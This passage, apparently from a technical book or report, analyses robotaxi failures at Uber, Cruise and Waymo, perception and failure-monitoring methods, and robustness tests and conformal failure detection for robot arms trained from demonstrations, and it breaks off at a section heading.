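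Chow's way of weighing errors against rejections supports waiting. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car, H the harm of moving in that case, and W the harm of blocking the lane while a person checks. Moving is better only if qH is less than W, so the car should move only if:

q < W / H

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking the lane for a few minutes, moving the car is justified only if the probability of dragging someone is below 0.1%. The probability was surely much higher, because the taxi had just hit something that its software treated as a possible pedestrian, seconds after losing track of a real one nearby.

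The software failed at different steps in the two crashes. Uber's software detected a person early but did not predict her path, so the car did not react until it was too late. Cruise's software correctly braked for something it could not identify, but then carried out a response meant for another kind of collision.

The woman in San Francisco survived with severe injuries. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel's legal review, which Cruise released. At those briefings, Cruise tried to show a full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according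 to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the review covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not GM's.

### Detecting obstacles without naming them

Researchers have developed several perception methods for objects that don't fit the categories a car's software recognizes. The investigators did not test these methods on the crash data, so the judgements below about what each would have changed are inferred from the published timelines.

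Class-agnostic obstacle detection looks for anything solid in the car's way, whatever it is. In one common version, the software divides the surroundings into small cells and estimates the probability that each is occupied. It stores the log-odds, l, and updates them with every sensor reading:

l_new = l_old + log [p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the cell is occupied, given only the latest reading. If a cell starts at 50% and three independent readings each indicate 70%, the probability rises to 93%. The formula doesn't use a label, so a deer, a mattress and a woman with a bicycle all count as obstacles. Steam and blowing plastic bags can count too, so the method may cause needless braking.

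This alone would probably not have been enough in Tempe. Uber's software could already register an object as "other" without identifying it, but it ignored such objects unless they were directly in the car's path. Herzberg started to enter the lane only about 1.5 seconds before impact.

Tracking the obstacle's movement, even without a label, would probably have prevented the crash. If an object is 6 metres to the side of the car's path and 4.5 metres away one second later, it will enter the path after three more seconds at the same speed, whether it is a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Lidar first detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, which left enough time to measure her movement and stop. Uber's later simulation is consistent with this.

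In San Francisco, obstacle detection of this kind did make a difference, because the taxi braked when it detected occupied space. But the software also needed to keep the obstacle in memory. If something is directly in front of the bumper at the moment of impact and no sensor records it leaving, the safest assumption is that it is still there. A rule like this would probably have kept the taxi stopped, if it could override the pullover maneuver.

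### Anomaly segmentation on road scenes

Segmentation software labels every pixel of an image as, for instance, road, car or person. Anomaly segmentation also scores how unfamiliar each pixel is, often with the same softmax, energy or distance formulas that researchers use for whole images. Pixels that score above a threshold form a mask, which the car can use to determine the unfamiliar object's location and rough shape.

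False alarms are a serious problem because each image has so many pixels. Suppose an obstacle covers 1,000 pixels in an image of two million. A detector that finds 95% of the obstacle's pixels and wrongly flags 1% of the others will mark 950 pixels on the obstacle and about 20,000 elsewhere. Software can discard small scattered patches, but a distant obstacle is also a small patch. At twice the distance, the same object covers about 250 pixels. A score averaged over pixels therefore depends mostly on large, nearby obstacles, although a fast car has to detect distant ones to stop in time.

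Anomaly segmentation would probably have changed little in the Tempe crash. People and bicycles are familiar classes, so the method might not have flagged their pixels as unusual, even though the combination was unusual. Even a perfect mask would only have marked an object of unknown class, and the system had already detected such an object and predicted that it would stay still.

The detector might have helped after the impact in San Francisco. Legs rarely appear beside a rear wheel in side-camera images, and a mask marking them as unfamiliar could have been a reason for the taxi not to move. This is more speculative than the inference about obstacle memory, because the detector might equally have accepted the legs as part of a familiar class. The taxi would also have needed a rule to stay still until the mask disappeared.

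### Open-world object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. Ordinary training teaches it to ignore everything outside its list of classes. Open-world object detection, which Joseph and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines open-set recognition with learning new classes later. *Open World Object Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a cycle. The detector first proposes boxes for objects of any kind, then labels each as a known class or as "unknown". People or labelling software name some of the unknown objects, and the detector learns the new classes while trying not to forget the old ones.

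The usual benchmark divides the 80 classes of the COCO photographs into four groups of 20. Researchers train the detector on one group at a time, so at first the other 60 classes count as unknown. They report its average precision on known classes and its unknown recall, the share of labelled objects from unknown classes that it marks as unknown.

Unknown recall doesn't count false alarms, so a detector could improve its score by drawing "unknown" boxes all over the image. Measuring false alarms is difficult because COCO's labels cover only 80 classes, so a box around an unlabelled drain cover could be a correct detection or a mistake. On a road, a false alarm could make the car brake for no reason.

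This method would probably not have prevented either crash. In Tempe, the label "unknown" would have meant the same as "other", and the software already had classes for people and bicycles. Nobody could have supplied a label within six seconds. In San Francisco, locating the woman correctly did not require a new class. The learning cycle takes days or months, so it could help a fleet handle later objects of the same kind, but not the first car to encounter one.

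### Predicting a missed pedestrian

A detector can miss a person in an ordinary picture yet find everyone in a strange one, so Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train a monitor to predict the detector's mistakes directly. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on photographs of people and labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone. A person counted as found only if the overlap between the detector's box and the correct box was at least half of their combined area.

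The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a network pre-trained on a wide range of unlabelled images. It turns each network's features into a vector of 64 numbers and calculates the cosine similarity, s, between the two vectors. CLIP uses the same measure to match images with names.

Training treats (1 − s)/2 as the probability that the image is unsafe, so it pushes the vectors together when YOLOv8 finds everyone and apart when it misses someone. In use, the monitor rejects an image if s is below 0.843. The researchers chose this threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject 5% of safe images. Two random vectors of this length are almost never that similar, so the researchers expect meaningless input to trigger an alarm.

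The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The shifted images include cartoons, sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Bad weather | Average over all shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| Failure prediction | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

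On ordinary photographs, measuring unfamiliarity was almost useless for separating safe images from unsafe ones. The nearest-neighbour monitor had an AUROC of 54.3%, where 50% is chance, against 92.9% for failure prediction. Failure prediction had an advantage because it trained on examples of YOLOv8's mistakes, while the nearest-neighbour monitor had only safe images. But a simpler monitor that used DINO's features and the same labels raised the share of people found to only 69.1%.

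Most of the advantage disappeared on shifted images. Failure prediction beat nearest neighbours by only 1.4 points on average, and YOLOv8 still missed about two-thirds of the people in the images that failure prediction accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues claim in their conclusion that recall was 85% on both familiar and new kinds of image, but they report 34.2% for the new ones in their results. The monitor had learned which ordinary pictures YOLOv8 handled poorly, and what it learned applied only partly to unfamiliar ones.

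The results also do not show how much of the time a car would have to drive without its detector. A monitor can improve these figures by rejecting difficult images, such as those of crowds, but a car in a city centre cannot ignore every crowded street. The researchers did not test the method on road video or measure its delay, which could be considerable because the method runs two large networks.

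In Tempe, Uber's software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a monitor of this kind would have had a real failure to detect. If it had worked at night and raised an alarm three or four seconds before impact, it could have alerted the operator or slowed the car, which might have prevented her death. In San Francisco, the taxi's software began losing track of the woman about two seconds before impact, so an alarm could have come early enough to slow the taxi or even prevent the collision. Both inferences assume that the monitor would be accurate on scenes quite unlike the photographs it was tested on.

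The car's response to an alarm would matter just as much. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that an alarm could start a "minimal risk maneuver". In San Francisco, the taxi dragged the woman while performing such a manoeuvre, so after the first impact an alarm would have helped only if it had made the taxi stay where it was.

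## Waymo's robotaxis at school buses, floods and roadworks, 2025–2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen US cities. The fleet had 4,488 cars in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A year earlier, the cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, according to *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (NPR, 2025). At that rate, the fleet encounters a situation that arises once in a million miles about twice a week, while someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 83 years.

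Waymo's problems have mostly been smaller failures, usually without injuries, in which many cars with the same software made the same mistake, whereas the Uber and Cruise crashes were single events.

Much of the public evidence comes from recalls. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so a recall may not require a garage visit. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars after minor crashes with gates, chains and similar obstacles, but every affected car already had the new software (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025)). NHTSA publishes the recall reports but Waymo writes them, so the causes listed are the company's own findings.

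| Situation | Did the software recognise it? | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Stopped or slowed, then drove on | New software |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Slowed, then drove on | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Closed freeway ramps, April 2026 | No | Drove past the closure signs | Freeway restrictions, later new software |
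| Closed freeway lanes, May 2026 | Not always | Drove in between the cones | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
| Officer directing traffic, May 2026 | Yes, at first | Stopped, then moved off | New software |

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had begun collecting its own cases. It documented 19, none of which caused injuries. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

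In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 cars, Waymo explains why its cars sometimes drove on after stopping or slowing down for school buses. Waymo had programmed them not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

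This rule had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software classified the car as obstructing someone. The fault came from the combination of the old rule and the new predictions, so tests of either one alone could have missed it.

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. It knows of 12 traffic citations that resulted from the fault in that time.

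The August release can't explain all the violations, because the six cases that Atlanta's schools counted began in May 2025, three months earlier (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). Violations also continued after the update. The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

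In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to determine whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterwards (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026.

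Both statements could be true if the update only partly fixed the problem. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the update lasted almost a year. If there were, for example, 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to about 2.5. The lack of citations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

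### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The water carried it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*).

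This would count as a success by every detection measure in the earlier sections. The software detected the hazard in time to slow down but the fallback failed, so a better detector would have added little.

Slowing down is a reasonable first response to uncertainty because it gives the sensors more time, but the car must then decide whether to continue. At the edge of floodwater, it should stop unless it has good evidence that the water is shallow. Driving in slowly delays traffic and still puts the car in the flood. A lower speed makes most collisions less severe, but it does not stop a current from sweeping the car away.

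Waymo described the defect as affecting "higher speed roadways" and left the field for its cause blank. A plausible reason for the difference is that a stationary car on a fast road may be hit from behind, but the comparison of harms used for the Cruise taxi still applies. If entering deep water is 200 times as harmful as stopping in the lane, the car should stop whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 0.5%. The chance was surely higher than that for water the software had already classed as potentially impassable.

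The recall covered 3,791 cars. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This measure was temporary, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first restrictions were therefore probably incomplete.

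### Freeway roadworks

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, lists 13 entries into construction zones in spring 2026: one on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix, and seven on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area.

In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. The roadworks were planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars away even if the cameras missed the signs.

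The Bay Area cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to a failure to recognise the construction zone, to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or to both. The second cause can arise because planning software commonly gives each possible path a penalty score and chooses the path with the lowest. Suppose that passing close to a swerving truck adds 50 points and crossing a line of cones adds 30. The car will then drive into the roadworks, even if it has identified every cone correctly. Raising the penalty for crossing cones to 500 would prevent this, but could also leave the car stuck when a road worker waves traffic through a gap.

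In the school-bus fault, the software also had two sensible rules that conflicted, and it gave priority to the wrong one. Neither fault required an unfamiliar object.

Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that during a ride in May, the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it, and eventually turned off into a residential area (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

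Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix events and again on 19 May. Its new software, installed between 16 and 29 June, recognises roadworks better and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises a later recall report, lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered active roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

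California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state until it shows that it has corrected the faults. The restriction became public on 17 November and does not apply to ordinary streets. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the day of the order, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The company continued freeway tests with people behind the wheel.

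On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for driving in closed freeway lanes, this time covering its whole driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said none of the closed-lane events behind this recall had caused a collision or an injury.

### Police officers in the road

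The DMV's order also cites an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, a patrol car holds back traffic by weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on so that nobody can overtake. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the first one he saw confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the officer's intention was clear enough.

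A patrol car and an empty lane are both familiar to driving software. Here the rule about using the lane had changed, and a detector that examines one object at a time can miss that kind of novelty. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, similarly told a local television station that automated cars can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context" (WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026)).

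Waymo's second recall of 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It also covers all 4,488 cars, across the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. AutoSpies' summary of the report describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer for a moment, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into the path of a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction.

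The car had recognised and obeyed the signal, but it stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight. The Uber and Cruise cars had likewise lost information about people they had detected. All three systems needed a rule for how long to rely on something they could no longer observe. An instruction to stop should probably hold until someone cancels it. Waymo began installing a corrective update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, before the recall.

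### The San Francisco power cut and remote assistance

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo cars shut down in the streets. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes this to the cars' inability to operate without working signals. That explanation does not establish whether the software failed to recognise the dark signals or recognised them but could not respond adequately, for example by working out whose turn it was to go.

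Stopping is usually a safe response for one car, but it is less safe when many cars stop at once, because they block junctions that other drivers and fire engines need. A power cut makes this likely, since it creates the same difficulty for every car in the area.

A power cut is also a hard case for remote assistance, in which an employee elsewhere looks at a car's sensor data and answers a question or suggests a route. The number of employees a company needs depends on how many cars request help at the same time. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car requests help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute. Those 500 requests an hour would keep about eight employees continuously busy. During a power cut, each car might reach 20 dark signals an hour and request help at four of them. The resulting 4,000 requests an hour would occupy about 67 employees. With a staff of 20, most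 of the cars would be standing still and waiting.

Remote assistance can also fail because the car does not request it. The cars in Phoenix missed the closure signs, so nothing prompted a request. The car in San Antonio did have reason to request help, and if it had stopped at the water's edge, a person could have looked at the flood and told it to turn round. At the school buses, the software was uncertain but drove on without requesting help.

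Waymo's June remedy for roadworks allows more remote assistance once a car has entered a construction zone. This may get cars out sooner, but it cannot stop them from entering, and they drove into closed lanes again that autumn.

### Narrowing where the cars drive

Waymo often responded first by reducing its operational design domain, the conditions in which it allows the cars to drive. It did this five times between April and November 2026, by imposing the flood restrictions, limiting freeway driving in April, May and November, and pausing service in Georgia and Texas.

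Such restrictions are quick to introduce. The flood restrictions took effect on the day of the incident, while new software for the school-bus fault came eight weeks after the first known case. A restriction also works when no one knows why the software failed.

Restricting where and when the cars drive protects them only from hazards that someone can locate in advance. Forecasts cover heavy rain, and road authorities know about planned works, but nobody can map a traffic break or a power cut beforehand. School buses are an intermediate case because they run at known hours. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., which would have prevented most encounters. Waymo's recall report listed only new software as the remedy.

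Restrictions cost Waymo money, so it has a reason to lift them early. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told the *New York Times* that robotaxis need freeways to serve airports, and that airport service is a large part of the business's potential value. In both spring and autumn, Waymo's cars returned to freeways after a correction and then entered roadworks again. The later failures may have differed from the earlier ones, but each correction left some way for a car to enter a closed lane.

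### Learning from rare events

The recall reports show that fleet records can reveal a fault quickly. Waymo found the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, traced the cause within about five weeks, and then changed every car. Human drivers have no equivalent, since other drivers learn very little from one person's mistake at a school bus.

The records are much less useful for showing how widely a correction applies. The thirteen entries into roadworks came from only three days in two regions, and the cars on each day may have encountered the same signs or cones. As with the three deer photographed at dusk, a correction based on these examples can fit the recorded closures without covering the next one, which may have different signs, cones or lighting.

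A company can add variety by staging scenes, for example by borrowing a bus from a school district and recording its lights and stop arm from many angles in an empty car park. Such recordings would help a car to recognise buses, but the fault that Waymo found in 2025 was not one of recognition. The software had concluded that the car was obstructing the bus, and a staged test for that fault would have to include whatever led to that conclusion.

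Simulation makes it easier to vary a scene. Engineers can replay a recorded encounter with new software, as Uber did after its crash, or move the bus and add a cyclist. A generative world model is a network that learns from recordings how scenes look and develop. It can then produce artificial camera or lidar data for scenes that no car has recorded, such as a flood on a familiar street.

These simulated scenes have two limitations. Someone has to think of requesting a flood, a traffic break or a hidden police officer, and the model has to reproduce the relevant details accurately. If its training data contained few floods, it may have learned little about how deep, moving water looks to a sensor. A car that passes the test might then have learned to handle only the simulated water.

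The school-bus case gives some evidence of the limits of testing before release, whatever mix of methods Waymo used. Its checks did not stop the faulty August release, and violations continued after the November update, for which the company reports "successful validation". Tests can confirm that new software handles the failures engineers know about, but Waymo's tests evidently did not cover every way a car could pass a stopped bus.

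### The crash record

Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. In 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), the company's figures by November 2026 were 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

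These are the company's own calculations, but other evidence is consistent with them. NPR reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re reached the same conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling.

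Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars. Its vehicles were also involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November (Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026)). These figures are not adjusted for miles driven, so they mostly reflect how much Waymo drives.

Waymo's good average safety record comes mainly from city streets and provides little evidence about how safe its freeway service is. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before freeway rides began, out of a total of a little over 170 million by June 2026 (TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*).

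An average can also stay good while the cars do badly in rare situations. Let w be the share of miles driven in such situations. Let a be the fleet's crash rate in ordinary driving and b its rate in the rare situations, both as multiples of the human rate. If human drivers crash equally often in the two, the fleet's overall rate relative to theirs is:

(1 − w) · a + w · b

Suppose one mile in 10,000 is unusual, and the fleet has a tenth of the human crash rate on ordinary miles but ten times the human rate on unusual ones. Its overall crash rate is 0.9999 × 0.1 + 0.0001 × 10, or about 0.101 times the human rate. A regulator who looked only at this average would see about 90% fewer crashes than with human drivers and would not notice the high rate on unusual miles.

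Many of the failures do not affect Waymo's crash rate. The company reports no collisions from the school-bus fault, so driving past those buses left the rate unchanged, even though a child could have stepped out in front of a car. The crash rate would reflect that danger only after a car hit someone. Regulators who act on violations can intervene earlier, as California's DMV did when it restricted freeway driving after events in which nobody was injured.

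A single fault can also affect several cars in a fleet. A person who misreads a road closure drives one car into the roadworks, but seven Waymo cars entered roadworks on 18 May. If workers had been in those lanes, one fault could have caused several crashes that day. The average offers limited reassurance about such a fault, because it combines many software versions, and a new release can introduce a mistake that did not occur in any of the earlier miles.

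## Robot arms trained from demonstrations

Engineers can program a factory arm to repeat one exact movement, but they can't write down every movement needed to fold a crumpled towel. Researchers therefore often use imitation learning, in which a robot learns a task from recordings of a person who performs it, usually by steering the same arm. Demonstrations are scarce, like specialists' labels, because each one takes a person's time.

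### Why small errors grow

Each recorded demonstration pairs observations, such as camera images and joint positions, with the person's actions. Training fits a policy, a function that predicts the action from the observation. A policy's actions determine what it observes next, unlike a classifier's answers. If the gripper moves a centimetre too far to the left, the next image may show a view that appears in no demonstration. The policy then has little basis for its next action, which may take the arm further off course. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a 2010 paper, calls the result a compounding of errors.

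Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 1% of familiar steps and never recovers from a mistake. It would score 99% on the recorded demonstrations, but 63% of its 100-step runs would go off course. These 100-step runs would spend an average of 37 steps off course, compared with an average of one mistaken step if the policy always recovered at once. In short tasks, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of steps off course, from 0.5 in a 10-step task to 2.0 in a 20-step task.

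The 2010 paper's remedy, DAgger, has the robot run its own policy and an expert supply the right action for each state the robot reaches. Engineers then retrain the policy on all the data so far. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that repeating this cycle teaches the policy to recover from its own mistakes. The original tests used video games, where mistakes are harmless. Using DAgger on a real arm requires letting it make mistakes around real objects and having an expert available in every round.

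### Models that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models extend imitation learning to many tasks. Developers start with a model pre-trained on images and text, then train it on large collections of robot recordings. The model receives camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction, and predicts a short series of movements. The robot carries out the first few before the model predicts again. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for these models, reports that they succeed on up to 80–90% of attempts at tasks from their training but only 30–60% at new ones.

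Most developers report results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in object positions too small for a person to notice. A model could therefore score well by memorising movements.

One test varied the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used models, succeeded on more than 90% of the standard tasks but on almost none when the objects were in new positions. π0.5, a successor to π0, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks.

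The main results of Zhou and colleagues support a simple explanation, that the models were often repeating a familiar movement. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a tin of soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, it grasped at the empty space. It also fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx". Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues say that slight rewording severely affects the models, which is hard to reconcile with the robot's response to "xxx".

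### Seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven conditions separately. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for four models. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA, and π0-FAST is a variant of π0.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera position or angle | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
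| Arm's starting position | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

Changes to the camera and the arm's starting position affected success most. Some moved the camera to twice its original distance, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. A second camera on the wrist helped, presumably because its view of the gripper stays much the same when the other camera moves. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate after a camera change was 59.7% with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it.

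Wording may have a smaller effect because the model often ignores the instruction. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without an instruction as with one. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of soup in a familiar scene, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. If every training scene comes with a single instruction, the model can identify the task from the picture alone and doesn't have to learn to use the words.

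Combined changes also reduced success more than their separate effects would predict. If two changes each left 80% of successes intact, independent effects would leave 64%. OpenVLA-OFT consistently kept fewer successes than this kind of calculation predicts. Tests of one change at a time can therefore overstate how well a robot will do in a new room, where the lighting, background and layout all differ.

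Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Average success on their benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. It rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting position changed. The same software generated the variations for training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would handle kinds of change that the researchers did not include.

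### Newer models and real robots

By 2026, average success rates were higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model succeeded on 87.8% of LIBERO-Plus tasks, 2.1 percentage points more than π0.5, and on 98.2% of the standard tasks. Its success rate was 96.2% with altered starting positions, where most earlier models had failed, but changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested another model without extra training, and that model's success rate fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% on the altered ones.

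A model can also resist most changes and still have one severe weakness. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model whose success rate fell by less than two percentage points when the lighting, background or image noise changed, but from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved.

Results on real arms show similar weaknesses. In *H-VLA* (2026), π0 and π0.5 succeeded on 31% of attempts after the researchers moved the objects, while the paper's own model reached 83%. *Robust-WAM* (2026) changed only the colour of the light, from white to purple or cyan. One existing model's success rate fell from 64.0% to 26.7% and another's from 80.0% to 57.3%. Both papers introduced competing models, so independent tests might find smaller differences. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) extends controlled tests to long household tasks, in which early errors have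 more time to compound.

### Learning what success looks like

A runtime monitor could stop a failing robot before it does damage. Training the monitor on examples of failure is difficult because even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. A robot putting a square nut on a peg might drop the nut early or late, tilt it, or never pick it up.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called FAIL-Detect that learns only from successful runs. It scores how unfamiliar each moment of a run is. In the best version, a network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector, which should be larger for observations unlike those in the demonstrations.

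Another of their scores uses two networks. The first has random, fixed parameters, and the second learns to reproduce the first's output on successful demonstrations. Because the second network is trained only on these demonstrations, a large difference between the two outputs suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

The monitor must also keep up with the robot. STAC, an earlier method by Agia and colleagues, samples 256 possible plans at each step and checks whether they are consistent with those from the previous step. In Xu and colleagues' test, this took 1.45 seconds per step, while their own noise-based score took 0.04 seconds or less.

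### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set an alarm threshold with a known limit on false alarms. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that it makes no assumptions about the model and very few about the data. In its simplest form, for a robot monitor, the procedure is:

1. Record n successful runs that played no part in training the monitor.
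2. Take the highest score from each run, because a single high score at any moment would trigger an alarm.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the acceptable share of false alarms, α, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 successful runs and α = 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If the robot makes another successful run under the same conditions, that run's highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, from 96th to 100th. The probability of a false alarm is therefore 5%, and ties can only lower it. Using the 94th smallest score as the threshold would raise the probability to 6%.

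The method needs at least 19 runs to limit false alarms to 5%. With 19, as in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), k is also 19, so the threshold is the highest score. With 12 runs, even a threshold at the highest score only guarantees a limit of 1/13, or 7.7%. Xu and colleagues had between 12 and 23 runs for this step in their tests on real robots, so some of their thresholds could not strictly guarantee 5%.

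FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes during the run, since a score that is normal while the gripper closes on an object may signal a problem while the arm is still approaching. The software first calculates the average score at each step across one group of successful runs. For each run in a second group, it finds the largest amount by which the score exceeds that average, after adjusting for normal variation. It then sorts these amounts and chooses a cut-off as before. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC this kind of threshold on the nut task, the average time before an alarm fell from 352 steps to 119. A successful run took about 151 steps, so the original alarm usually came too late to be useful.

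### What the 5% does not cover

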